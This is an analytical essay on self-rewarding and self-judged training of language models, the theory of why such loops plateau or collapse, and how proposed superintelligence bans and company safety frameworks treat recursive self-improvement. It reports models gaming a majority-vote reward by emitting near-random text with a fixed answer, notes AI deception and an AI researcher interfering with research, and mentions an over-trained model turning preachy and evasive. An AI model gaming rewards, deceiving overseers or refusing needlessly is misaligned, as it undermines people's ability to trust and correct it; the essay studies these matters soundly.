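DeepSeek then trained the model to write proofs, with the verifier supplying the reward. The model also had to assess its own proof, and the accuracy of that assessment determined 24% of the reward. As the proofs improved, experts found them harder to mark, so DeepSeek ran the verifier many times on each proof and had the reported errors checked in the same way. In the last two iterations, labels produced this way replaced human labels entirely. The finished system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90.

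That is a far larger improvement than any in the chat experiments, but still in one domain. In December 2025 DeepSeek used the same data and reward method in V3.2-Speciale, a general reasoning model, which also reached gold-medal level in the International Olympiad in Informatics. But Speciale had plenty of other training for programming, so that result is weak evidence that grading proofs helps with code.

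| System | What improved | What anchored the judge beforehand | What anchored it during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Instruction-following, and judging slightly | Human rankings of answers | Nothing external |
| Zhang and colleagues | Mathematics, but not judging | Human labels for steps, comparisons by o1 | Nothing external |
| Yu and colleagues | Judging | Judgments by GPT-4o, checked against known labels | Known labels for every pair |
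| Kimi K2 | Many domains, with the share due to self-critique unknown | Preference data | Tasks that a program can check |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Writing and checking proofs | Experts' scores | Experts' scores until the last two iterations |

Newer systems such as J-Zero, whose judge began as another team's reward model, also still rely on a signal from outside the model. None of these experiments shows a model improving across many domains through its own judgments alone. Companies may have better unpublished results.

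### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence, pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department has written rules, and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

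Sanders and Casar's definition of superintelligence changed within weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their first summary, covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. The press release for the bill, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers only AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. Both versions add a second test, whether the system could disempower humanity.

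Both tests measure capability, so it doesn't matter whether a model learned from its own grades or from human rankings. DeepSeekMath-V2 beats the best human entrants at the Putnam, but it would still fall outside the first test because mathematics is one domain. A prosecutor might try to count algebra, geometry and number theory as separate domains, and the bill's drafters should prevent that. The law covers the models a training loop produces, and it covers the loop itself only when the next round would push a model past the capability threshold.

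The first summary would have changed this, because it also covered any system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the forbidden capabilities. Suppose a model falls just short of those capabilities, and three rounds of self-rewarding training would give it them. Zhang and colleagues needed 2,400 questions for their three rounds, which is surely easy by the standards of AI development. The model would then be illegal before anyone trained it further, because the loop already exists and is easy to run. The description in the later press release omits the phrase.

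The pause works differently again, because it goes by size. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that it covers systems trained on at least $10^{25}$ operations. A common estimate of training operations is six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens. For Kimi K2 that gives

$$6 \times (32 \times 10^{9}) \times (15.5 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3 \times 10^{24}$$

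which is less than a third of the threshold. The model underneath DeepSeekMath-V2 comes out only slightly higher. An American company could therefore go on running self-judging loops on models of this size throughout the pause, while a clumsier but larger model would have to wait.

### Does the bill mention self-improvement?

Casar told reporters that the bill he and Sanders unveiled targets "recursive self-improvement", which Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* explains as models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input. In the press release, he talks about halting "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". Both descriptions fit an automated researcher much better than a model that grades essays.

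The relevant provision seems to be a list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including a system's capacity to modify its own functions. Reports differ on what happens if a system has one of these characteristics. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a ban on systems that display them, while Stan's account of the official summary describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for.

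If the characteristic is a warning sign, a company that runs self-rewarding training can expect closer attention from the new department. If it is grounds for a ban, the legality of that training depends on whether a model that grades its own answers "modifies its own functions" when a separate program changes the weights, and a court could decide that question either way.

Roll Call also lists the capacity to deceive humans, which existing chatbots have to some degree. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. If the provision really is a ban, that objection looks right, and its effect on self-rewarding training would matter much less than its prohibition of most current models.

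### The British draft

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft for the British Parliament, defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. The definition doesn't compare AI with human intelligence. Developing a superintelligence intentionally or recklessly would carry a sentence of up to life in prison.

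This is also a test of the resulting model. A self-rewarding chatbot that gets better at writing recipes poses no military threat. But ControlAI adds rules on "precursors", two of which concern training loops.

One proposed restriction concerns four precursor skills: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. Ministers would have to prescribe precautions against material improvements in these skills, and the precautions must also cover other capabilities likely to produce "transferable gains" in the four. The law would therefore treat narrow and general improvements differently. A developer whose loop improves only a model's programming would have little to fear, but if that skill carries over into hacking, a court would presume, in a prosecution for recklessness, that the developer had run a substantial risk. Developers would therefore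 have to test for skills that the loop was not used to train. The papers on self-rewarding and meta-rewarding training report no tests of any of the four.

The other rule covers the process itself. The draft never uses the term "self-improvement", but it describes self-rewarding training more closely than most texts that do. It bans "automated AI research and development", and its examples include AI systems that generate "training signals" to improve AI systems, or that modify "feedback, reward or self-correction mechanisms". The judge generates a training signal whenever it grades an answer, and in meta-rewarding training the meta-judge arguably modifies one of these mechanisms.

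The ban applies only if the AI acts with "material autonomy", meaning that it influences the objectives, designs or methods of the research and no person specified or approved these before each important stage. People designed the published experiments in advance, so the ban would not apply to them. It would apply much more readily to a run that an agent designed.

The second condition concerns the developer's objective. ControlAI's definition covers pursuing the objective of enabling AI systems to carry out AI research to a substantial extent. Two companies could run the same self-rewarding script on the same model, one to make a friendlier assistant and the other as a step towards an autonomous researcher. Only the second would be pursuing the banned objective, even if its model turned out no better at research than the first company's.

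### Safety work that also raises capability

A company's purpose also matters under Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, because the exemption for safety work depends on someone being able to distinguish that work from capability research. Anthropic's best-known training method is a good test of whether anyone can.

Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published Constitutional AI in December 2022. They wanted to train a model to decline to do harm without having people label thousands of harmful answers. In the first stage, a model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer using a written principle, and rewrites it. The researchers used 16 such principles and fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, this model writes pairs of answers, and a language model with fixed weights picks the answer in each pair that better fits a principle. A preference model is trained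 on these choices and supplies the reward for reinforcement learning.

The first stage is a fairly pure case of training on a model's own judgments, and the second resembles a loop with a frozen judge. People still wrote the principles and supplied the helpfulness labels. The preference model learned from roughly 183,000 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness, and gave a single reward for both.

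The resulting model was less harmful than one trained on human harmlessness labels, at a similar level of helpfulness, and much less evasive. It tended to explain its objections where the older model had refused to engage. But with too much training, it became preachy and fell back on stock phrases.

Suppose Anthropic finishes a new frontier model and, on the second day of the wait, uses it to pick the less harmful of two answers for its successor's training. The aim is safety, so the exemption should cover the work. But the same run also makes the successor more helpful and better at many tasks. The run is allowed if the exemption depends on the aim, but if it depends on the effect, the run has to wait, and so does almost any safety training done alongside ordinary training.

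Neither a test of aims nor a test of effects is satisfactory. If the rule depends on aims, the company can choose how its project is classified, and people can sincerely describe the same project either way. A test of effects would penalize a team whose safety method happened to make the model more useful, and nobody can apply it until the training run is over.

It would be more practical to ask what qualities the new model grades answers for. If it only compares answers for harmlessness, while people or an older model judge helpfulness, its contribution is safety work, even though the whole run improves capability. If it also chooses the more helpful answer, that part is ordinary self-rewarding training and should wait. An inspector could check this by reading the judge's instructions, which is much easier than establishing what a company intended.

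This test would not settle everything, because improvements in judging spread from one subject to another. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, after a single course of training, the model outscored Alibaba's version by 4.2 points at judging safety and by 11.3 at judging reasoning. A company that trained a better safety judge could easily end up with a better mathematics judge too.

ControlAI avoids the problem by offering no general exemption for safety research. Someone charged with intentionally developing superintelligence could not argue in their defense that the work was meant to be beneficial or was "an adjunct to research for other purposes". Constitutional AI would probably be legal under the British draft, but only because people wrote the principles and designed the method.

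DeepSeek's model may be the hardest case. Part of its reward was for assessing its own proofs honestly, so it did better by admitting a gap than by claiming success. Training a model to admit its mistakes is a very clear example of safety research, but here it was also part of the training for a system that outscored every human entrant in the Putnam mathematics competition.

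## Whether the gains continue after the first rounds

DeepSeekMath-V2 learned to grade proofs from thousands of scores by mathematicians. A loop that runs purely on a model's own judgments has no such scores, so it isn't obvious why it should improve the model at all, let alone keep improving it. The comparison with RSI depends heavily on whether the gains continue, because Good's machines far surpass people only if each improvement makes another possible.

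A loop plateaus when further rounds bring little or no gain, and it collapses when they make the model worse or make its answers uniform.

### Making the best answer the usual answer

By the data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, processing data can't add information that the data didn't contain. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, reconcile this with the gains researchers have measured by arguing that a model contains knowledge it can't easily use. It may give a good answer only occasionally, yet correctly judge that answer to be good. Training then makes the model give that answer reliably, a process they call sharpening.

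Suppose a model answers the same arithmetic question many times. It gives the right answer 40% of the time and two wrong answers 35% and 25% of the time, and it rates the right answer highest. Training on its own ratings can raise its accuracy on this question to nearly 100% without teaching it any arithmetic. If it had rated one of the wrong answers highest, the same training would have reduced its accuracy to zero.

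Formally, a sharpened model $\hat{\pi}$ approximately satisfies

$$\hat{\pi}(x) \approx \arg\max_{y}\; r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x;\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

where $x$ is the request, $y$ runs over all possible answers, $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the starting model and $r_{\text{self}}$ is the score that the starting model gives the answer. The score can be a written judgment or some measure of the model's confidence.

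This definition does not consider whether answers are correct, which implies a ceiling on accuracy. If the starting model's top-rated answer is right for 60% of questions, sharpening can raise its accuracy to at most 60%, however many rounds it runs. The ceiling is fixed only if the judge is fixed. In self-rewarding training, the judge changes every round, so a different answer may be rated highest, and the ceiling can move up or down.

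The model also has to produce its best answer now and then, or there is nothing to reward. For the simple case where the score is the answer's probability, Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $y^*(x)$ is the top-rated answer. They prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples and scores the starting model's answers needs a number of samples proportional to this coefficient. If the best answer turns up once in fifty attempts, the four attempts that Yuan and colleagues used will include it only about 8% of the time. Methods that deliberately explore unusual answers can avoid this limit.

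### The gap between judging and answering

A related account is based on how much better a model is at judging answers than at producing them. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls this difference the generation-verification gap. Suppose a model answers 40% of a set of problems correctly, then marks its own answers, and 46% of those it accepts are correct. The gap is six percentage points, and a model that learns to imitate the accepted answers should end up near 46%.

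In symbols,

$$\text{gap}(f_t) = J\big(f_t[w]\big) - J(f_t), \qquad J(f_{t+1}) - J(f_t) \;\ge\; \text{gap}(f_t) - \varepsilon$$

where $f_t$ is the model after $t$ rounds, $J$ is the average quality of its answers, $f_t[w]$ stands for the same answers after the model has filtered or reweighted them by its own judgments, and $\varepsilon$ is the error in imitating them. Song and colleagues assume that the new version lands within $\varepsilon$ of the filtered answers in either direction, so the gain can't exceed the gap plus $\varepsilon$ either. When the gap closes, the loop stops.

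On this account, the gains have no ceiling fixed in advance. When Song and colleagues had different models answer and judge, the gap widened with a stronger judge and narrowed with a stronger answerer, whose remaining mistakes are harder to spot. In self-rewarding training, the same weights do both jobs, and the gap can stay open if judging improves as fast as answering. But Yuan and colleagues' judge barely improved during the loop, which makes continued gains seem less likely.

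Song and colleagues also trained four models from Alibaba's Qwen-1.5 family, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on school mathematics over repeated rounds, with each model judging its own solutions. The gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, and it lasted no longer in the larger models than in the smaller ones. Part of the first-round improvement came from the two smaller models learning to put the answer in the required format, which isn't really self-improvement.

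The models' answers also became less varied. A common measure of variety is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. It rose from round to round for small $k$ but fell for large $k$, so the models had stopped giving some correct answers that they used to find occasionally.

Whether there is a gap at all depends on the task. On 3,610 factual questions, the Qwen-2 models gained less than one point by checking their own answers, since a model that can't produce the right answer can't recognise it either. On small sudoku puzzles, the 72-billion-parameter model solved 8.8% and had a gap of 17 points, while the smaller models had essentially no gap and couldn't reliably check even a finished grid. A loop of this kind may therefore teach a large model to solve puzzles, but it is a poor way to teach facts to a model of any size.

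### A guarantee about confidence

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* is more optimistic about running many rounds. Its mathematical model takes the logarithm of the probability that the current version gives an answer, $r_t(y \mid x) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$, as the reward. The main theorem bounds how often the final version lacks confidence in its own favourite answer:

$$F_T \;\lesssim\; \frac{A + B_T}{\gamma\,\delta\,n^{1/2}}, \qquad A = c^{-1/2}, \qquad B_T = \kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

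The sign $\lesssim$ means that the bound leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The other symbols have these meanings:

- $T$ is the number of rounds and $n$ the number of pairs of answers in each round.
- $F_T$ is the failure rate, the share of requests for which the final version gives its own favourite answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less. The number $\delta$ is the tolerated shortfall from certainty.
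- $\kappa_0$ is the coverage coefficient of the starting model. It is large if the model is unsure of its favourite answers.
- $c$ is the lowest probability that any version gives its own favourite answer to any request.
- $\gamma$ is the smallest lead of a favourite over the runner-up, as the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

The term $B_T$ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds $T$, so a poor start matters less and less. But with only one round, the paper proves, any algorithm can fail often if the starting model is unsure enough. The term $A$ doesn't depend on $T$, so once the effect of the start has worn off, only more data per round improves the bound. The theorem that explains why the method works therefore also predicts that its gains will plateau.

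More importantly, a model can satisfy the guarantee by being confident, even if its answers are wrong. For example, a model that answers "Sydney" with 99% probability whenever it is asked for the capital of Australia fully satisfies it, although the capital is Canberra.

The assumed reward also differs greatly from a prompted judge. Yuan and colleagues' judge reads an answer against a marking scheme and can give full marks to an answer that the model would rarely write. It can also be wrong in ways that have little to do with probability, such as in how it treats length. A log-probability reward tends to favour short answers, because every extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one. The paper avoids this issue by giving all answers the same length. The answers in Yuan and colleagues' experiment more than doubled in length, so their judge favoured longer answers.

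For long answers, the bound may not guarantee anything. An answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a total probability of about 0.00003. With 5,000 pairs a round, a favourite nine times as likely as the runner-up and $\delta = 0.1$, the formula gives a failure rate of at most 12, ignoring constants, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. For a one-word answer that always has at least a 20% chance, the formula gives at most 0.14, so the theory fits short answers to mathematics questions much better than essays.

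### How little three versions show

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* cites Yuan and colleagues among the experiments that match its prediction of quick early gains and then a plateau. But their win rate rose by 5.44 percentage points in one round and 5.06 in the next, and two gains can't show a plateau. The second gain is 7% smaller than the first. If every later gain shrinks by 7% as well, the win rate approaches

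$$20.44 + 5.06 \times \frac{0.93}{1-0.93} \approx 88\%$$

If each gain from then on is half the previous one, the remaining gains add up to 5.06 points and the ceiling is 25.5%. Both patterns fit the published figures exactly.

| If later gains | Fourth version | Fifth version | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay at 5.06 points | 25.5% | 30.6% | None short of 100% |
| shrink by 7% a round | 25.1% | 29.5% | About 88% |
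| halve each round | 23.0% | 24.2% | About 25.5% |

The 7% drop between the two gains is well within the noise. If each comparison on the benchmark's 805 requests is treated as an independent win or loss, the difference between the gains has a standard error of about three percentage points, and the observed difference is 0.38 points. The gains could easily have been growing. Clearly distinguishing the halving pattern from the other two would take roughly two more rounds.

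In Wu and colleagues' comparison run, which used ordinary self-rewarding training, the model gained 1.4, 3.5 and 4.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 in the first three rounds, but only 0.6 in the fourth. Anyone who stopped after the third round could have been misled into reporting accelerating self-improvement.

### Longer answers and contradictory opinions

A loop can also appear to be improving a model after the gains have stopped. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran three self-rewarding rounds on Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The model's raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose in every round.

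| Version | Raw win rate | Win rate adjusted for length | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 16.1% | 23.5% | 1,549 |
| Round 1 | 26.1% | 26.7% | 1,916 |
| Round 2 | 27.2% | 24.8% | 2,446 |
| Round 3 | 28.4% | 24.0% | 2,871 |

After adjustment for answer length, all the improvement came in the first round, and most of it then disappeared. The judge's preference for long answers has a larger effect each round, because each version learns from the previous version's longer answers and nothing in the loop counteracts this.

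Zhou and colleagues also found that the model contradicted itself. Training with DPO leaves a model with a second way of ranking answers, the reward implied by how much more likely it has become to write each one. The written judge and the implied reward disagreed on about half of all pairs, as often as two coin tosses would. On new pairs, disagreement went from 49.5% in the first round to 52.5% in the third. So the judge was often rejecting the very preferences that earlier training had built in, and at least one of the two opinions had to be wrong each time. (This was a weak judge. On a standard test of judging, the written judgments of the two Mistral models were right only about 50% and 60% of the time.)

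Their remedy trains the two opinions to agree, learns only from pairs on which they agree, and penalises length. Mistral-7B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate then rose from 22.1% to 28.8%, 34.8% and 35.0%. This gain is much larger, but it still seems to level off. Mistral-7B, a less capable starting model, gained 3.7, 4.0 and then 6.4 points, and had not levelled off after three rounds. Neither model got noticeably better at school mathematics or general knowledge.

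### Mistakes that confirm themselves

Mathematics makes it easier to see what goes wrong, because researchers can compare the model's rewards with the right answers. Many recent experiments replace the written judgment with a majority vote. The model answers each problem several times, and an answer is rewarded if it agrees with the majority. This is still training on the model's own judgments, since every vote comes from the model. Researchers usually make one small update to the model after each handful of problems, so a run has hundreds of these steps, whereas Yuan and colleagues ran two rounds.

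*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes how errors build up. Suppose a model answers a problem 16 times, giving the same wrong answer ten times, the right answer four times, and other wrong answers twice. The majority vote rewards the ten and withholds the reward from the four, so 14 of the 16 rewards are wrong. After some training, the model gives the wrong answer 14 times and the right one twice, and all 16 rewards are wrong. Training therefore reinforces a mistake more strongly when the model is more confident in it.

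They also deliberately inserted errors into the rewards on synthetic arithmetic problems. For the same total amount of error, rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward right ones. Self-rewarding training drifts towards the more damaging kind of error.

In the main experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 competition problems and tested it on six benchmarks.

| Source of the reward | Average accuracy | Pass@8 |
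|---|---|---|
| No further training | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| Known correct answers | 38.9% | 55.5% |
| The model as written judge | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Combined vote of two models | 37.5% | 52.8% |

The model's accuracy fell by almost half with the written judge, which is closest to the method of Yuan and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues got steady gains from a model of the same family, but they had first taught it to judge with thousands of checked comparisons. These results suggest that it is risky to use a model as a judge without first training it to judge.

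The last column supports the sharpening account. After training with majority voting, the model was right more often on a single attempt but solved fewer problems in eight attempts (pass@8) than before. It became more reliable on problems it could already solve and lost some it could solve occasionally. Even training on the correct answers raised pass@8 by less than a point.

### When the answers become too similar

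Some plateaus are harmless. In most of these experiments, training compares each answer's reward with the average reward for the same problem. If all the answers agree, every reward equals the average, so that problem no longer changes the model's weights, whether the answer is right or wrong.

Something similar can happen with DPO, which gives a narrow win as much weight as a clear one. As the model improves, its good and bad answers become closer in quality, and more of the labels become little better than guesses, especially if the judge's scores have become as inflated as they did in Wu and colleagues' work. The useful signal shrinks while the noise stays about the same, so at some point the model mostly learns the judge's arbitrary preferences.

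### One answer to every question

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) kept training after accuracy peaked. They used the same model as Tan and colleagues, with 32 attempts at each problem and 16 problems per step. At first, training on majority-vote answers worked about as well as training on the correct answers and roughly doubled the model's test accuracy. On the hardest of three training sets, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, before the model had seen every problem. It then fell sharply, while training on the correct answers kept raising it slowly.

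When the model collapsed, its reward jumped because it had started answering every problem with a string of nearly random text followed by the same final answer. The reward measured how often an answer matched the majority of the model's own answers, so giving the same answer every time earned a perfect score.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single problem, a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right. The speed at which this happens varies a good deal. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), only one combination of model and subject, a mathematics model training on mathematics, stayed stable under prolonged majority-vote training. When the same model was trained with its own confidence as the reward, it collapsed after about 200 steps.

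A model whose performance in mathematics collapses can keep its other abilities. *Co-rewarding* (2025) tested models on code and general knowledge before and after such a collapse. Models trained on majority votes did about as well as before, possibly because they had only picked up a habit of writing a fixed final answer. Models trained on confidence got worse at these tasks too.

Sometimes the model converges without collapsing. Shafayat and colleagues also trained on 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. For nearly every problem, the model soon gave the same answer on each attempt, but the answers differed between problems and its accuracy held up. With so few problems, its answers to each one agreed before training put any pressure on it to take the shortcut of answering every problem the same way.

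### Paying the model to disagree

An obvious response is to reward rare answers. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, work out how large the bonus must be. In a group of $G$ attempts, they add $-c_b \log(\text{share})$ to the reward, where "share" is the fraction of attempts that gave the same answer. Suppose all but one attempt agree. The lone dissenter gets no majority reward but a bonus of $c_b \log G$. Each of the others gets 1 plus a tiny bonus of $c_b \log\frac{G}{G-1}$. Dissent pays if

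$$c_b \;>\; \frac{1}{\log(G-1)}$$

For groups of eight, the threshold for $c_b$ is 0.514. With $c_b = 0.6$, the dissenting answer receives 1.25 and the others 1.08, so the dissenting answer becomes more common. With $c_b = 0.45$, it receives 0.94 and the others 1.06, so it slowly disappears.

The test used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 128 competition problems, chosen so that the model's initial majority answer was wrong on half of them. After 200 steps without a bonus, a single answer made up at least 95% of the attempts on 66% to 79% of the eligible problems. With a bonus of 0.6, this happened on at most 2%. The bonus only worked if the program added it before rescaling the rewards within each group. When the program added it afterwards, the model collapsed as if there were no bonus.

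The bonus prevented collapse but barely improved the model's accuracy on single attempts, which rose from 35.4% to 36.5%. Without the bonus, it rose to 48.1%. The bonus did help the model solve more of the problems at least once in 32 attempts, 71.0% against 56.1% without it. Hwang and Hwang also had a separate model that grades reasoning choose the best of 32 attempts. Accuracy was then 56.9% with the bonus and 52.6% without it, but 60.3% for the model before self-training, so self-training had made this model less useful to anyone with a good outside judge.

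The bonus can't correct a wrong majority either. It treats all answers alike, so in Hwang and Hwang's analysis of a single problem it never changes their ranking. If the wrong answer leads at the start, it still leads at the end, though its lead shrinks.

### What the repairs can fix

Meta-judging deals with a judge that doesn't improve, because it gives the judge some training of its own. But the meta-judge has the same weights as the judge and probably many of the same blind spots, and in Wu and colleagues' experiment it had a strong bias towards high scores by the second round. Consistency checks remove the pairs on which a model contradicts itself, but they don't help when both of its judgments share a mistake.

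Combining two models helps more, provided they make different mistakes. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, the pair ended within 1.4 points of the result from training on the correct answers. Song and colleagues found a smaller benefit from combining different kinds of self-check within a single model. When they accepted only answers that passed all three checks, the largest Qwen-2 model's gap was 3.7 points, compared with 2.5 for the best single check.

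Shafayat and colleagues prevented collapse by having the starting model vote once on every problem and using those votes as fixed labels throughout training. The results were as good as with constantly updated votes, and training was more stable. This weakens the comparison with RSI, because updating the judge is the part of the loop that looks recursive, and it apparently added little besides instability. Training on only the easiest third of the problems, which the model could identify by how strongly its own answers agreed, also prevented collapse for three passes through the data.

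Of these repairs, only an external signal can distinguish a confident mistake from a confident right answer. The signal can be small. Shafayat and colleagues found that correct answers to 1% of the problems were enough to show when to stop training, although stopping then preserves the model's peak performance without raising it. Chen and colleagues rank the signals researchers use from strongest to weakest, starting with formal proof checkers and ending with a model's unaided assessment of itself, and observe that self-improvement so far follows the same order.

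### The longest runs

Whether a loop has ever kept improving without an external signal depends on what counts as sustained improvement. Shafayat and colleagues' run on the easier problems lasted roughly 1,100 steps. Tan and colleagues went much further with their pair of models, increasing the unlabelled training data from 8,000 to 1,024,000 examples, and accuracy rose smoothly over the whole range. If sustained improvement means that more practice keeps helping, this comes close, and nobody told the models which answers were right. But the questions had short, comparable answers, so that a program could count the votes. The experiment also varied the amount of data rather than the number of generations, and didn't test whether each version became a better teacher for the next.

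The evidence on written judgments, the kind a general assistant would need, covers three or four rounds. None of these experiments shows a prompted judge improving a model over dozens of rounds without outside information, but that doesn't rule it out. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), a paper on majority voting, describes when training without labels works as an unsettled question, and AI companies may have unpublished results from longer runs.

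To find out whether the gains continue, researchers would have to follow the models through many rounds, as Pu and colleagues recommend, and test them on something the loop doesn't grade. The answer can depend on the test. Zhou and colleagues' Mistral-7B-Instruct improved for three rounds in a row by raw win rate, but for only one after adjustment for length.

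## Thresholds based on the pace of AI progress

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each written a safety framework, a voluntary document that sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and lists the precautions the company will take once a model crosses one. All three frameworks have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. Whether improvement continues also matters for these thresholds, but across a company's successive models rather than the rounds of one training run.

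The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* reached version 3.1 in April 2026, but the table uses the previous version's definitions of its two levels, from September 2025.

| Threshold | What the company looks at | Over what period | What follows |
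|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Whether the model helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career research engineer | No set period; the comparison is with 2024 | Tighter security, and no release until OpenAI has sufficiently reduced the risks |
| OpenAI, Critical | Whether the model is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Several months, for the speed-up | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
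| Anthropic, automated R&D | Whether models could replace all its researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or progress has doubled, plausibly because of AI | A year's progress, against the fastest pace over at least three model generations | Security projects, logging of AI development, published risk reports and outside review |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Whether AI has substantially sped up AI progress | No set period; the comparison is with historical rates | A detailed safety review before release or large-scale internal use |
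| Google DeepMind, automation | Whether a model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | None | The same review, with stronger security |

None of these definitions mentions where a model's training signal comes from, so a company could train its models entirely on their own judgments without crossing any threshold in the table. It could also cross all of them using only human labels.

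### A fifth of the time, for several months

OpenAI uses its Critical level to define recursive self-improvement, which it equates here with fully automated AI research. It gives the step from o1 to o3, two of its reasoning models, as an example of a generation, and making such a step in four weeks as an example of the speed-up.

The speed-up has to last for several months. If a self-rewarding run improved a model by a whole generation in four weeks and then levelled off, as most published loops with written judgments seem to do, it would not meet this test. OpenAI would need a second such improvement, and probably a third, to meet it.

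OpenAI could not be sure it had crossed the line until it had spent three months at five times the 2024 pace, by which point it would have made fifteen months' worth of 2024 progress. This delay is presumably why the definition also has an early indicator, the superhuman research scientist, which has no minimum duration. But *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critical post, points out that OpenAI gives no criterion for telling such a scientist from today's models, which are already superhuman at some narrow tasks. It also objects that OpenAI never defines the safeguards that would let development resume. Both objections seem fair, and these omissions leave much to the judgment of OpenAI, the company that would have to stop.

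### Twice the pace, and because of AI

Anthropic's threshold is lower and in some ways more precise. The company will consider it crossed if its models could replace its entire research staff at no more than about five times the cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that is probably related to automated research.

Anthropic tightened the wording of the second situation in April 2026, after readers found the language about doubling unclear. First, the company must now observe or expect progress in overall AI capabilities at double both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen, over at least three model generations, without significant help from AI. Second, it must be plausible that the doubling is largely due to the automation of research or engineering, not to more staff, more computing power or general productivity, and the trend must look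 likely to accelerate progress further.

Doubling is harder than it sounds. In Anthropic's own illustration, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently, which makes a ninefold "effective scale-up". Twice the progress means two such years in one, so the scale-up has to be about $9 \times 9 = 81$, not 18. If $C$ is the yearly growth in computing power and $A$ the yearly gain in efficiency, the pace in normal years per calendar year is

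$$\text{pace} = \frac{\log(C \times A)}{\log 9}$$

AI researchers can improve algorithms much more easily than they can build data centres. If computing power still only triples, $A$ has to reach 27 to double the overall pace of progress, which means three normal years of algorithmic progress in one.

Crossing Anthropic's threshold has milder consequences than crossing OpenAI's Critical level. Anthropic says that it will work on unusually ambitious security, keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development, test its models' alignment systematically and publish the results, with at least one outside reviewer. It also describes what the whole industry should do at this point, including protecting model weights against the best-resourced states, but it does not promise to do so alone. It commits to delaying development as needed only if it is clearly ahead, with good evidence that no competitor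 will soon have a similar model. (The 14-day wait before a new model may do capabilities research is a separate rule, and it applies whether or not progress has doubled.)

### "Substantially" faster

Google DeepMind's acceleration level has no numerical threshold. The February 2025 version gave twice the 2020–2024 rate as an example of a substantial speed-up, but the September version dropped that example. The September version also changed the level to cover models that had been used to accelerate AI development in this way, rather than models that could be.

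That makes it the purest outcome test of the three, since analysts only have to decide whether progress has sped up and whether AI is the reason, not what a model is able to do. But because the threshold has no figure attached, two honest analysts could disagree about whether a 40% speed-up meets it. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the latest update, considers the update an improvement overall but notes that the framework still relies on internal judgment, with limited outside accountability. The update also merges the sections on research automation and misalignment, which makes sense because an AI that does a company's research has more chances to interfere with it.

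### An invented company

An example with invented numbers makes it easier to see what counts as "attributable to AI". A company goes through three phases, each lasting three years and producing one model a year. In the first, people label all the answers. In the second, the models judge their own answers, and everything else stays the same. In the third, AI systems also design and run most experiments, and the company happens to buy computing power faster.

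| Invented figures, per year | Human labels | Self-judged training | AI researchers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | 3× | 3× | 4× |
| Gain in algorithmic efficiency | 3× | 3.6× | 24× |
| Effective scale-up | 9× | 10.8× | 96× |
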